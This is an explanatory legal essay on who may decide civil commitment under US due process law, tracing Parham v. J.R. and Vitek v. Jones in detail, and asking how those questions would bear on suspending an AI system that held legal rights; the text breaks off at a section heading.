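# Clinicians or judges: who may decide on civil commitment, and who could decide to suspend an AI system

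## What is decided when a person is committed or an AI is suspended?

Civil commitment is the confinement of a person in a mental hospital by legal authority and without a criminal charge. A relative, a doctor or a state agency requests the confinement, a hospital carries it out, and someone must find that the person meets the legal conditions for it. In the United States, sometimes a judge makes this finding, sometimes an administrative panel, and sometimes the hospital's own doctor. Lawyers call a decision-maker with no stake in the outcome a neutral factfinder. The confining party is whoever seeks or carries out the confinement, and much of commitment law concerns how independent the factfinder must be from that party.

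Stopping an AI system because it has become dangerous resembles commitment in some ways. Someone decides that the system is unsafe and stops it, temporarily or permanently. But unlike a patient, who has rights against the hospital, an AI system currently has no rights against anyone.

### What a commitment rests on

State laws differ in wording, but the findings behind a commitment are usually some combination of illness, need for treatment, and danger to oneself or others. Georgia's rules for children in the 1970s, described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), are an example. A hospital superintendent could take in a child for "observation and diagnosis" when a parent or guardian applied. To keep the child longer, the superintendent had to find "evidence of mental illness" and that the child was "suitable for treatment" in the hospital. That standard did not include danger,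 but Atlanta Regional Hospital had a policy of refusing voluntary patients unless its staff found them a threat to themselves or others. Augusta Regional Hospital's criterion was whether the child needed hospitalization. A child who was ill but not dangerous could therefore qualify for admission in Augusta and be refused in Atlanta.

These findings call for different kinds of knowledge. A clinician diagnoses illness by examining the patient. To judge the need for treatment, the clinician also has to know what the hospital can offer and whether an outpatient clinic or a foster home would do as well. Judging danger means predicting what the patient will do, and a clinician may be able to help estimate the odds. But medical training does not settle how high the odds must be before the state may lock a person up.

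In *Judicial Deference to Nonlegal Decisionmakers* (1993), Bersoff, a professor of both law and psychology, argues that the Supreme Court wrongly assumed that commitment cases raise mainly medical questions, when they are ultimately about liberty, autonomy and dignity. Doctors are the natural people to make medical findings, but they have no special claim to make these findings if they are partly judgments about how much freedom a person should lose because of a risk.

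The findings can also differ within a single case. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the state wanted to keep confining a man who had been acquitted by reason of insanity. He was no longer mentally ill, and Bersoff recounts that no professional at his hearing would say definitively that he would endanger the community. The Supreme Court held that his continued confinement was unconstitutional.

### Due process and the Mathews test

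Due process is the US constitutional rule that government may not take life, liberty or property without fair procedure. It binds only government and those whose conduct the law attributes to government, a requirement lawyers call state action. It also applies only when a protected interest is at stake. A liberty interest is a freedom important enough that government must follow fair procedure before or after taking it away, such as freedom from confinement in a hospital.

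Fair procedure does not always mean a trial. It may mean an adversary hearing, at which each side can present evidence and question the other's witnesses, or it may mean much less. To work out how much a given situation requires, American courts use the Mathews test, after *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. A judge weighs three things:

- the private interest that the government's action affects;
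- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the extra procedure would cost.

Suppose a state lets one staff psychiatrist hold an adult patient for ninety days. A woman facing such a hold argues that due process entitles her to an examination by a second psychiatrist, from outside the hospital, before the hold begins.

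Her private interest is strong because she stands to lose three months of physical freedom and perhaps her job. She may also carry the label of mental illness afterwards, and in *Parham* the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that a person has a protectible interest in not receiving that label by mistake.

The risk of error is harder to assess, so an example with invented numbers may help. Suppose that of every 100 patients whom staff psychiatrists hold, 10 do not meet the legal conditions, and that a second examination by an outside psychiatrist would identify 6 of those 10, sparing them a wrongful confinement. Suppose also that a full adversary hearing, with lawyers and a judge, would identify 7. The hearing looks valuable compared with the existing procedure, but it spares only one more person than the second examination would. The test always compares procedures, and the result depends heavily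 on which two the judge compares. Extra procedure can also cause errors, by releasing people who did need the hospital.

The burdens on the government are 100 extra examinations, the fees for them, and the delay before treatment starts. Examining other hospitals' patients also takes psychiatrists away from treating their own.

On these figures, the woman has a reasonable case for her second psychiatrist and a weaker one for a judge. If outside psychiatrists had simply endorsed what their colleagues had written and spotted none of the 10, the safeguard would protect nobody, and her argument would fail however much her freedom was worth. A judge who applies the test seldom has such figures and has to estimate them. Those estimates can depend heavily on assumptions about how reliable doctors are and how much a court hearing improves accuracy. In *Parham*, the Court assumed that a more formal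 hearing would not significantly reduce the risk of error, and it let a hospital doctor act as the neutral factfinder for children whose parents or guardians sought their admission.

### From doctors to judges and partway back

Lawyers and clinicians have long contended over this power. Bersoff quotes Harry Elmer Barnes, a writer on punishment, who claimed in 1930 that lawyers and judges had controlled "the insane classes" a century earlier and that society had since handed that control to trained experts. Barnes approved of the change and wanted the same for criminals, but others objected to giving experts such power. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), a special board of a Virginia state hospital had made the initial decision to sterilize a young woman, Carrie Buck. The Supreme Court approved the law despite her lawyer's warning that doing so would bring a "reign of doctors".

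Until the late 1960s, most American states committed people by a medical process in which the statement of two physicians was enough. The patient had no lawyer and no hearing, and the only recourse was a petition for habeas corpus, which asks a judge to rule on whether a detention is lawful.

Public opinion turned in the 1960s and early 1970s, and state legislatures followed. Mary Durham and John La Fond, whose 1985 account Bersoff reproduces, describe a change from a "medical" model of commitment to a "legal" one. The medical model gives a psychiatrist broad authority to hospitalize anyone he or she finds mentally ill and in need of treatment, while the legal model limits that authority with substantive and procedural safeguards. The shift took time, and a 1971 count by Samuel Brakel and Ronald Rock, cited by Bersoff, found 33 jurisdictions that still permitted involuntary commitment by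 medical certificate or administrative tribunal. Because the count includes panels as well as doctors, it covers all jurisdictions that let someone other than a court decide, not only those that left the decision to two physicians.

Beginning with *Parham* in 1979, the Supreme Court moved partway back toward deferring to professionals. In *Vitek v. Jones* (1980), on the transfer of prisoners to mental hospitals, the Court required a hearing but accepted a decision-maker from inside the institution. *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982) limited judges' power to second-guess professionals' treatment decisions, and *Washington v. Harper* (1990) let medical staff decide whether to medicate a prisoner against his will. Bersoff sees these rulings as a return to the attitudes judges held before the patients' rights movement. He also finds them hard to reconcile with what the justices had written about psychiatry.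 Chief Justice Burger, who wrote the *Parham* opinion, had earlier declared in *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975) that there could be little responsible debate about the "uncertainty of diagnosis" in the field.

Clinicians never fully regained the power to decide on commitment. In *Zinermon v. Burch* (1990), psychiatrists had admitted a man as a voluntary patient without judging whether he was capable of consenting, and so bypassed the judicial hearing that state law gave to involuntary patients. The Court treated their failure as an abuse of the power the state had delegated to them.

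### What it means to suspend an AI system

Suspending, or pausing, an AI system means stopping it while keeping what is needed to restart it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) describes this kind of off-switch as a reversible suspension that stores the system's weights and state. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine how it responds. The state is the record of what it was doing when it stopped, such as the conversation or task in progress. An operator who keeps both can in principle resume the same system at the same point, while one who keeps only the weights can restart the same model but loses the work in progress.

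Deletion is irreversible because it destroys the weights and every backup. A retrained system may return to service within days, but its altered weights make it behave differently. A developer that withdraws a model from sale closes it to customers but may keep running it internally. Unlike a patient, a model can run as many copies at once, so an order to suspend "the system" has to specify whether it covers one copy or all of them.

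Legislators have begun to treat some of these measures as separate remedies. A bill in the Tennessee General Assembly (2026) would have let a court order a defendant to suspend an AI system until the defendant had corrected the unlawful conduct, and the same order could also have required retraining. The legislature dropped both remedies, and the version enacted in May 2026 only requires a state commission to study AI and report by the end of January 2027, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. That autumn, New York went further and enacted a law on companion chatbots and children. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* lists shutting down the chatbot and destroying data as separate items among the possible penalties. "Data" may mean users' records rather than the model, so the second penalty need not involve deleting the system.

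### The legal status of AI systems

American law treats an AI system as property that people and companies own and operate. It is not a legal person and has no rights or duties of its own. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that it has not been settled whether courts will regard AI as a product, a service, a platform or something else. The position in Europe is similar. Adevărul's *Inteligența artificială ar putea avea drepturi* reports the view of the Romanian law professor Mircea Duțu that present law gives AI no legal personality or rights, and that the EU's rules are there to protect people.

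Four states have gone beyond this default and forbidden AI personhood by statute. Idaho was first, in 2022. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) bars personhood for artificial intelligence, environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects, and preserves the status of corporations. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) is the most explicit about whom it binds. It forbids governmental entities, including courts, to grant or recognize legal personhood in an AI, and its definition of personhood covers the rights and obligations of both individuals and other legal persons, such as companies. Tennessee joined in April 2026 with a shorter act, which the law firm Orrick tracks as SB 837. According to FastDemocracy, the act excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person"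 in the state's code.

More may follow. AI Frontiers counts such bills in 12 states since 2022.

- Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, by the count in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). By June the state had enacted little on AI beyond a law for schools, and the bill's sponsor was talking of new versions of his ideas, as HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported.
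- In Ohio, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood. Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, also chairs the House technology committee, and in November 2026 he said that none of the AI bills before the committee was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*.
- A Kentucky legislator announced a bill in September 2026 that would also stop defendants from using AI as a shield from criminal liability, as James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported.

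These statutes change little for now, since no AI system has the status they withhold. Their main effect, as AI Frontiers explains, is to stop state judges from recognizing AI personhood through case law. They cannot settle the matter nationally, because a state legislature cannot decide what "person" means in the US Constitution.

### Why the decider matters only where somebody holds a right

When people object to who made a decision, they are complaining about how somebody lost something, so there must be a person who can make that complaint. The owner of an old car may take it off the road after consulting a mechanic, a neighbour or nobody. No court will ask whether the mechanic was neutral, because the car has no claim to a fair hearing. If the city impounds the car, the owner does have that claim, and may well ask who made the decision and on what evidence.

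An AI system is treated as property, as a car is. A developer that pauses its own model may let an engineer, a committee or an automatic monitor decide, subject to its promises to customers and any regulatory requirements. If a government orders the pause, the developer can invoke due process to protect its own property and business, but no one is required to consider whether the decision is fair to the model.

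That would change for a rights-bearing AI, a hypothetical system with legal rights of its own, but how it changed would depend heavily on the kind of personhood the system had. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose granting AI any personhood, and they distinguish "natural" personhood, the basis of human-like protections, from the "juristic" personhood of bodies such as corporations. Juristic personhood might let an AI own property or make contracts without giving it any claim to keep running. Alexander and Simon suggest that natural personhood would bring something like a right to continued existence. They do not claim such rights for current systems, and they concede that switching off a system without rights may take less legal paperwork. If an AI had such a right, a government that wanted to suspend it would face the question hospitals have faced since the 1960s of whether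 its own experts may make the finding or someone else must.

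## Why did Parham v. J.R. let a hospital doctor decide?

*Parham v. J.R.* began with two boys who had each spent more than five years without a court order in Georgia's oldest and largest mental hospital, Central State Hospital in Milledgeville.

J.L. entered the hospital in May 1970, aged six. His school had expelled him as uncontrollable. After about two months of outpatient treatment, his mother, who had remarried and had another child, asked the hospital to take him indefinitely. The admitting doctor interviewed the family, accepted the parents' account that he was extremely aggressive, and diagnosed a "hyperkinetic reaction of childhood". J.L. went home in 1972, but his parents could not control him and soon brought him back. In 1974 they gave up their parental rights to the county. He died before the Supreme Court decided the case.

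J.R. had no parents to apply for him because the county had taken him from his family at three months old for severe neglect. He then lived in seven foster homes. When the seventh couple asked for his removal, Georgia's Department of Family and Children Services applied to Central State. The hospital admitted him in June 1970, when he was seven. Its admission team interviewed him three times and agreed unanimously that he would benefit from the hospital's "structured environment".

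By 1973 the hospital's staff wanted both boys out. *JL v. Parham* (1976), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia, quotes records in which staff pressed for a foster placement so that J.R. would not become a "permanently institutionalized child". Staff also recommended specialized foster care for J.L. The department found no home for J.R. and said it could not pay for private care for J.L. because he did not qualify for the federal welfare money that would have covered it. The boys sued in October 1975, on behalf of all children held in Georgia's hospitals under the same statute.

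### How Georgia's hospitals admitted children

Georgia had no statewide admission procedure, so each hospital's superintendent devised one. Usually a child first had outpatient treatment at a community mental health clinic. If that failed, the clinic referred the child to a regional hospital, where a psychiatrist and at least one other professional examined the child, read the clinic's records and interviewed the parents. The details varied a good deal among the seven hospitals that treated children.

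| Hospital | Who decided on admission | Refusals | Average stay, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Central | Admissions team, after clinic referral | 50% of referrals | 71 days |
| Augusta | Two psychiatrists had to approve | No figure | 92 days |
| Southwestern | Clinic and hospital staff jointly | No figure | 100 days |
| Savannah | A staff psychiatrist, after clinic referral | No figure | 127 days |
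| Atlanta | Admissions staff | About 25% of referrals | 161 days |
| Georgia Mental Health Institute | Staff team, with the deputy superintendent | No figure | 346 days |
| Central State | A psychiatrist and an "admissions evaluator" | 9 of 29 applicants | 456 days |

The refusals at West Central, Atlanta and Central State are the best evidence that the doctors did not automatically admit every child whom parents and clinics sent. The refusals don't show whether the doctors turned away the right children, and there are no figures for the other four hospitals. Most hospitals reviewed each child weekly after admission, but Central State did so only about every 60 days. The U.S. Supreme Court found nothing in the trial record to explain why children stayed so much longer at Central State.

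The trial court was more troubled that some of the children could have been cared for outside a hospital. On 31 October 1975 the hospitals held 140 children under the statute. They had been there for an average of 249.9 days, and one had been there for almost six years. Hospital staff said 46 of them would do best in foster care, a group home or some other setting outside a hospital. A commission set up at the request of the state's mental health director had reported in 1973 that more than half of the hospitalized children would not need to be there if other care existed. Money does not fully explain the shortage. A hospital place cost about $40,000 a year, according to the state, and a group home place cost $7,500. Yet the governor and legislative leaders declined to provide $180,000 for three group homes.

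The three trial judges held Georgia's procedure unconstitutional. They ruled that a child was entitled to at least notice and a hearing before an impartial tribunal, and they ordered the state to pay for care outside the hospitals for children who could use it.

### The Court's reasoning

The Supreme Court reversed in June 1979. Chief Justice Burger, writing for five justices, applied the Mathews test, starting with the child's interests. Nobody disputed that a child has a substantial liberty interest in avoiding needless confinement, or that the hospital's part in the decision was state action. Burger gave less weight to stigma. He argued that untreated symptoms put people off at least as much as news of treatment does, so wrongly refusing to admit a child could also damage the child's standing. Justice Stewart, who voted for Georgia on other grounds, disagreed, observing that the fact of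 having been in an institution "lasts forever", even though strange behavior may pass.

Burger then defined the private interest as a combination of the child's concerns and the parents'. Under the Mathews test, the private interest usually weighs in favor of more procedure. Here the parents were asking for the confinement, so part of the private interest weighed against a hearing.

Burger justified this with a presumption about parents. He wrote that parents have the maturity and judgment that children lack, and that the law has long assumed that "natural bonds of affection" lead them to do what is best for their children. In his view, a child's objection does not transfer the decision to the state, just as it would not for a tonsillectomy. He accepted that some parents neglect or abuse their children and that this was a reason for caution, but the trial court had found no instance of bad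 faith by a parent in the case.

The presumption that parents act in their child's best interests could not settle the case alone. In *Planned Parenthood of Central Missouri v. Danforth* (1976), the Court had struck down a law that gave parents an absolute veto over a minor's abortion, and the children's lawyers relied on it. Burger answered that Georgia's parents had no such absolute power, because the superintendent had to judge independently whether the child needed to be in the hospital. Parents kept full authority to seek care, subject to a doctor's examination. The doctor was essential to the ruling because, without one, the parents' power would have looked much more like the veto in *Danforth*.

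There are good reasons to doubt the presumption when a family is close to breaking up. Linda Tiano (1980), in a note on *Parham v. J.R.*, points out that parents may want a child in an institution because they are exhausted or short of money, or because the rest of the family needs them. She cites a Pennsylvania study in which children's objections to hospitalization appeared to be linked to low family income. This evidence is weak, as she concedes, and children's objections are little guide to why their parents applied. Justice Brennan, dissenting in part, observed that even loving parents may be unable to judge whether a hospital would be better than outpatient care.

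On the government's side, Burger thought hearings had three drawbacks. Parents might not seek help if they first had to defend their motives in an adversary hearing. Treatment would have to wait for what he called "time-consuming procedural minuets", a phrase that Perlin (1981), in *An Invitation to the Dance*, set out to rebut with evidence. And hearings would take up psychiatrists' time. On this last point he cited an American Psychiatric Association figure that the average staff psychiatrist in a hospital could give only 47% of his time to direct patient care. The figure shows that psychiatrists' time was scarce, but not how much of it hearings would take. It also came from a brief filed in support of the children.

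Burger's last argument was about accuracy. He wrote that whether the child was ill and whether the child could benefit from the available treatment were questions "essentially medical in character." He admitted that psychiatrists make mistakes, but argued that a judge would still have to reach a psychiatric conclusion, with less training. He cited studies of how short commitment hearings were to suggest that the protection they offered was largely illusory. He also quoted a dissent from *In re Roger S.* (1977), a California case in which the majority had refused to accept hospital staff as neutral factfinders for minors aged 14 and over.

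His description of the questions fits Georgia's standard, which left out danger and which the boys' lawyers had not challenged. But the list of 46 children suggests that "suitable for treatment" was only partly a medical matter. A psychiatrist could honestly conclude that a boy would be better off in a hospital than in a home that had rejected him, and better off still in a group home. The comparison that counted depended on what the state had chosen to fund.

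Burger also doubted that parents could "dump" a healthy child on a hospital without trained psychiatrists noticing. Tiano replies that noticing may not help much, because a doctor who sees that the parents want to be rid of a child can either send the child back to them or keep the child in the hospital, and may well think the hospital safer. A court could order a placement with a relative or in a foster home. Georgia's hospitals could refer suspected mistreatment to the Department of Family and Children Services, as Burger noted, but that department had failed to find a home for J.R.

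### What the doctor must be able to do

The Court concluded that a parent's decision carried enough risk of error to require an inquiry by a neutral factfinder. It then held that a staff physician could be that factfinder. Due process had never required the factfinder to be a lawyer or a judge, and it did not require a formal hearing here either. The ruling came with conditions:

- The physician must be free to judge independently the child's mental and emotional condition and need for treatment.
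- The inquiry must probe the child's background carefully, using all available sources, including parents, schools and social agencies.
- It must include an interview with the child.
- The physician must have authority to refuse any child who does not meet the medical standards for admission.
- A similarly independent procedure must review the child's need for confinement periodically.

Beyond this, Burger declined to specify how doctors should investigate, because diagnostic procedure was "not the business of judges".

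These conditions mainly protect a child from a mistake by the parents, because the doctor did not choose to bring the child in and can turn the family away. The conditions protect less against mistakes by the hospital, because the doctor works for it. Only the periodic review might catch those, and the reviewers differed by hospital. In Savannah, the first review included outsiders such as juvenile court judges. In Atlanta, reviewers from outside the staff looked at a random sample of cases each month. At Central State, the hospital's own staff reviewed the child after a week, and later reviews were informal.

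### The charge that hospitals want patients

Some of the outside briefs argued that hospital administrators may not be neutral, because institutions are under pressure to admit children unnecessarily. Burger wrote that this might happen "in some institutions in some places", and that courts could deal with such cases individually, for instance through habeas corpus. But he found no evidence of it at any of Georgia's hospitals. He also relied on the trial judges, who had ruled against the state but said they were "impressed by the conscientious, dedicated state employed psychiatrists".

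This answer depends almost entirely on the trial record, which was not strong. The trial judges had praised how faithfully the staff cared for the children, but that does not show that the staff were free to turn children away, since a conscientious doctor can still be under pressure to fill beds. The refusal rates are better evidence of that freedom, but they cover only three of the seven hospitals. Burger called the record "very sparse" on the hospitals' facilities and daily routines, and the children's expert witness had discussed only Central State. If lawyers in another state could prove that administrators overruled doctors who refused patients, *Parham* would give that state little protection, because the ruling's first condition is that the doctor be free to decide.

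The evidence from Georgia pointed to a different kind of pressure. Georgia's statute required a superintendent to discharge a patient who had improved so much that hospitalization was "no longer desirable". In practice, a child with nowhere to go could stay even after the staff had independently concluded that he should leave. Central State's staff asked for J.R.'s removal in 1973, and he was still there when he sued more than two years later.

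### When the state is the guardian

J.R. and some of the other children in the case were wards of the state when they entered the hospital. The state's child welfare department, rather than a parent, applied for their admission, and a state hospital admitted them. Both the department and the hospital answered to James Parham, the commissioner named in the case, so the state both requested the children's confinement and carried it out.

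The Court nevertheless required no more at admission for wards of the state than for children with parents. Nobody had challenged the presumption in a Georgia statute that the state would protect its wards' welfare, and there was no evidence that the department had tried to admit a child for reasons other than treatment. Neither the trial court nor the children's lawyers had asked for separate procedures for wards. Burger suggested that decisions about wards might even be more reliable, because the state keeps extensive files on them. In J.R.'s case, the doctor had a full social and medical history from the start, and three physicians independently recommended admission.

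Burger was less confident about what happened after wards were admitted. Parents who visit and complain can get a mistaken commitment corrected, but a ward may be "lost in the shuffle". He acknowledged some indication that J.R. had stayed longer because the department could not find him a foster home. He left it to the trial court to consider whether wards needed stronger reviews.

The opinion is weakest on children who are wards of the state. Its main reasons for avoiding a hearing were that one might deter parents from seeking help or lead the child to resent them, and neither applies to a social worker. According to Tiano, the American Psychiatric Association made the same point in its brief and suggested adversary hearings for wards before commitment. Two months after *Parham*, in *Johnson v. Solomon*, a federal court in Maryland required a full adversary hearing before a minor could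 be committed under that state's involuntary commitment law. The court reasoned that the state cannot be assumed to care as a loving parent would.

### Stewart and Brennan

Justice Stewart agreed with the result but thought most of Burger's analysis was unnecessary. He accepted that commitment is a severe loss of liberty. But he reasoned that an adult who voluntarily enters a state hospital cannot complain that the government has confined him, and that a child whose parent makes that choice is in the same position. Parents consent to major surgery on their children in state hospitals, and no one calls that a deprivation of liberty by the state. He took the same view of guardians, including the state when it stood in for parents. On this reasoning, the Constitution would not require a neutral doctor, though a legislature could choose to provide one. Stewart added that if he was wrong, Georgia's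 safeguards were more than sufficient.

Justice Brennan, joined by Justices Marshall and Stevens, agreed with the majority on one point, that no hearing is needed before admission when parents apply. A prior hearing could deter parents, delay treatment and set the child against them. So all nine justices rejected the trial court's demand for a hearing before these children were admitted.

Unlike the majority, Brennan would have required at least one hearing reasonably soon after admission, where the child would have the right to be present, have a representative, offer evidence and question witnesses. The hearing would not delay treatment, because the child would already be receiving it. Most of the evidence would come from hospital staff who had observed the child. The child's advocate would be opposing the doctor who wanted to keep him in the hospital, and would not have to call his parents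 liars to argue that he had improved. Brennan also thought a fair hearing might help treatment, because children who felt heard might cooperate more.

He also thought errors were common. He argued that psychiatrists tend to hospitalize when in doubt and that they see the child only briefly, at a time of unusual stress. He cited a federal finding that only 36% of patients under 20 at St. Elizabeths Hospital needed to be there, along with the Georgia commission's estimate. The commission's estimate does not quite prove his point, because it said most of the children could have left if other care had existed, and neither a hearing officer nor a psychiatrist could have created a group home. A hearing would, however, have shown the staff's own recommendations to someone outside the hospital.

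Brennan went further for wards of the state and would have required a hearing before admission, except in emergencies. He didn't think the statutory duty to act in the child's interest could replace a hearing. By the same logic, he wrote, criminal trials would be unnecessary because prosecutors are not supposed to prosecute the innocent.

### The Pennsylvania case and what remained open

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Secretary of Public Welfare of Pennsylvania v. Institutionalized Juveniles* (1979) applied the same conditions to Pennsylvania. A federal trial court there had ordered far more than Georgia's had: 48 hours' notice, a lawyer at every significant stage, a preliminary finding within 72 hours of admission, and a full hearing within two weeks where the state had to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. One of the court's three judges dissented, calling this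 "an overdose" of due process. The Supreme Court reversed, with the justices divided as they were in *Parham*.

Pennsylvania had written its procedures down, so the Court could assess the rules instead of reviewing each hospital separately. For mentally ill children under 14, a treatment team had to decide within 72 hours whether inpatient care was necessary, and staff had to re-examine each child at least every 30 days. A child who objected to the treatment plan could get a review by a professional from outside the team. Any responsible person could petition the juvenile court for a less restrictive placement, and that court then appointed a lawyer and held a hearing within ten days. Separate rules for children with intellectual disabilities required a referral from a doctor or psychologist and an independent examination by the institution's director.

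The Court described the team that examined each child as independent, although the team belonged to the hospital. The rules did not explain how staff reached a decision, and the Court's only witness on that was the director of one state hospital. It was unclear whether staff had used the children's background files when deciding on admission, but the Court assumed they had.

Brennan objected that children had to invoke Pennsylvania's better safeguards themselves. Older children with intellectual disabilities, and those confined as mentally ill, received a lawyer's telephone number within 24 hours of admission. Many could not read the explanation of their rights or use a telephone. He would have required the state to assign every child a representative who had to make the first contact.

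Both cases went back to the trial courts, where individual children could still argue that their own admissions had not met the conditions. The U.S. Supreme Court had held that periodic review was necessary, but it did not decide whether the reviews in either state were good enough to justify keeping a child, or what process was due to a Georgia child who asked to leave. It also did not decide whether a state may keep a child in a hospital because it has not paid for anywhere better. The Georgia judges had ordered the state to pay for better places as a remedy for a procedure they considered unfair, so their order fell once the Supreme Court found the procedure fair. The Court also left open Pennsylvania's argument that regulating private hospitals did not turn their admissions into state action, so neither ruling settles whether a private hospital that admits a child at a parent's request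 has to meet these conditions.

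## Why did Vitek v. Jones require a hearing but accept a decision-maker from inside?

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Vitek v. Jones* (1980) nine months after *Parham*. This time the state, rather than a parent, wanted to move someone into a mental hospital, and that person was an adult prisoner. A majority required an adversary hearing before the move, but allowed the person who ran the hearing and made the decision to work for the prison or the hospital.

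### How Larry Jones reached the hospital

Larry Jones began a three-to-nine-year sentence for robbery in Nebraska in 1974. In January 1975 officials moved him to the prison's hospital and, two days later, to solitary confinement, where he set his mattress on fire and burned himself severely. In the oral argument transcribed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Vitek v. Miller* (1978), his lawyer, Thomas Wurtz, reported Jones's explanation that he had lit the fire to get back to the hospital. The state regarded it as a suicide attempt.

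Jones spent five months in the burn unit of a private hospital. Nebraska then used a statute that let the director of corrections transfer a prisoner for "examination, study, and treatment". A physician or psychologist designated by the director first had to find that the prisoner "suffers from a mental disease or defect" and that the prison could not treat him properly. On such a finding, the state moved Jones to the security unit of the Lincoln Regional Center, a state mental hospital outside the prison system, without formal notice or a hearing.

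In *Miller v. Vitek* (1977), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska described how life in the mental hospital differed from life in prison. Patients were under constant supervision, spent most of their time on their wards and could not earn money. Staff often required them to take medication and join behavior modification programs, whereas the prison's own psychiatric unit did not treat inmates against their will. Wurtz told the justices that staff gave Jones Thorazine, an antipsychotic drug, on his first day, and that when he refused it, they strapped him down and injected him.

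It was unclear whether Jones had gone to the hospital against his will, because he had said yes when the psychiatrist who examined him before the transfer asked if he wanted to go. The district court's three judges still treated the transfer as involuntary, because Jones had no independent advice and may not have been competent to choose.

### Where a prisoner's liberty interest came from

A prisoner has already lost most of his freedom, so Jones first had to show that he still had some left to protect. In *Meachum v. Fano* and *Montanye v. Haymes* (both 1976), the Supreme Court had held that a state may move an inmate between prisons without a hearing, unless state law gives him reason to expect to stay where he is. Nebraska argued that a mental hospital was simply another place for Jones to serve his sentence, at least once a qualified person had certified that he was ill.

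Justice White, writing for the majority, found that Nebraska's statute created a liberty interest. The statute allowed a transfer only if the prisoner was mentally ill and the prison could not treat him, and the prison followed that rule in practice. A prisoner could therefore expect to stay out of the hospital unless both conditions were met.

White also found a liberty interest that did not depend on the statute. A conviction allows the state to confine someone, but not to classify him as mentally ill and treat him against his will without further procedure. White called these consequences "qualitatively different" from ordinary punishment. He relied on the stigma of the transfer combined with compulsory behavior modification, and did not hold that the hospital's tighter restrictions would have been enough by themselves.

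The difference between the two grounds matters because a legislature can repeal a statute. If Jones's right had come only from Nebraska's transfer law, the state could have removed it by letting the director send prisoners wherever he liked. At the second oral argument in *Vitek v. Jones* (1979), U.S. Supreme Court justices urged Wurtz to rely on the statute because it was the narrower ground. He kept insisting that the right existed without the statute, and the majority accepted both grounds. In *Fourteenth Amendment*, Knochel (1980) considers the constitutional ground more important because earlier decisions had treated state law as the source of prisoners' rights.

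Stigma was the harder to prove of the two harms that White combined. The district court had found only "some stigmatizing consequences". At the second argument, justices asked whether a mental hospital could carry more stigma than a penitentiary, and one suggested that lawyers prolonged the stigma by talking about it. Wurtz, who had no evidence beyond his own experience, replied that everyone in a small Nebraska town would know where a former patient had been, and that he could lose work as a result.

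Compelled treatment is a firmer basis for the decision. It also explains why a prisoner with appendicitis can go to an outside hospital without a hearing, since, as one justice observed, that prisoner is glad to go. The comparison came up repeatedly in 1978.

### Why the doctor's finding did not settle the matter

Nebraska also argued that, even if the statute gave Jones a right, the state had fully respected it once its designated professional made the required finding. In 1978 a justice asked Nebraska's lawyer, Melvin Kammerlohr, whether a transfer depended on a doctor making the finding or on the finding being true. Kammerlohr said it depended on the doctor making it. If he was right, there would have been nothing to examine at a hearing, since nobody denied that the doctor had made the finding.

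White rejected this argument, quoting an earlier opinion in which Justice Powell wrote that the right to due process comes "not by legislative grace, but by constitutional guarantee." A state can choose the conditions for a transfer, but once it promises to transfer only prisoners who meet them, federal constitutional law determines how carefully it must check that they do. Otherwise a legislature could create a right and cancel it in the same statute by providing a worthless procedure. White noted that the Court had already found states' own procedures inadequate for revoking parole, probation and sentence reductions for good behavior.

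Kammerlohr also objected that the hospital needed to examine a prisoner before anyone could hold a useful hearing about his illness, and that it would send him back if it found nothing to treat. This would have been more persuasive if Nebraska's law had allowed only a short transfer for observation. But the law also allowed treatment, and by Wurtz's account Jones received an injection before any evaluation. The statute also required a diagnosis before the transfer, so the state already had an opinion that its doctor could explain and the prisoner could challenge at a hearing.

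### The seven safeguards

The district court had used the Mathews test to decide what procedure Jones was due. His private interest was avoiding tighter confinement and the label of mental illness. The judges had no figures on how often one professional's opinion was wrong, but they thought the risk of error was "relatively high" when that opinion was the only safeguard and nobody could question it, especially as the prisoner might be too ill to understand it.

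On the other side, the judges accepted that Nebraska had a strong interest in getting ill prisoners to the place best equipped to treat them. But they saw little need for speed, because the prison had secure cells, a hospital and some psychiatric staff. They also thought that witnesses would cause less trouble than at a disciplinary hearing, since few of them would be fellow prisoners. They ordered these minimum safeguards:

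1. Written notice to the prisoner that the state is considering a transfer to a mental hospital.
2. A hearing, held long enough after the notice for him to prepare, at which the state discloses its evidence and he can speak and present documents.
3. An opportunity to call witnesses and to confront and cross-examine the state's witnesses, unless there is a finding of good cause to refuse.
4. An independent decision-maker.
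5. A written statement of the evidence and the reasons for the transfer.
6. A lawyer, whom the state must provide if the prisoner cannot afford one.
7. Effective and timely notice of all these rights.

The judges took the first five largely from *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972), a case about revoking parole. They added the lawyer because a mentally ill prisoner might have nobody else able to challenge the evidence, and the notice of rights because a prisoner cannot use rights he does not know about.

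The weakest part of the reasoning is the claim that transfers were not urgent. According to Kammerlohr, the prison no longer had a psychiatrist by April 1978. Wurtz himself said that the prison would not medicate a violent inmate by force and would have to send him to the Regional Center. When a justice asked whether a man attacking everyone around him must have a hearing first, Wurtz said yes, though probably a short one. White's opinion did not discuss emergencies.

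The safeguards also left gaps. The judges did not set a standard of proof. They let the prisoner call witnesses, but did not order the state to pay for a psychiatrist to testify for him. They also did not require the state to show that he was dangerous, because the transfer statute did not require it. Kammerlohr acknowledged that Nebraska might therefore transfer a prisoner it could not have committed if he were free.

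### An insider who had not examined the prisoner

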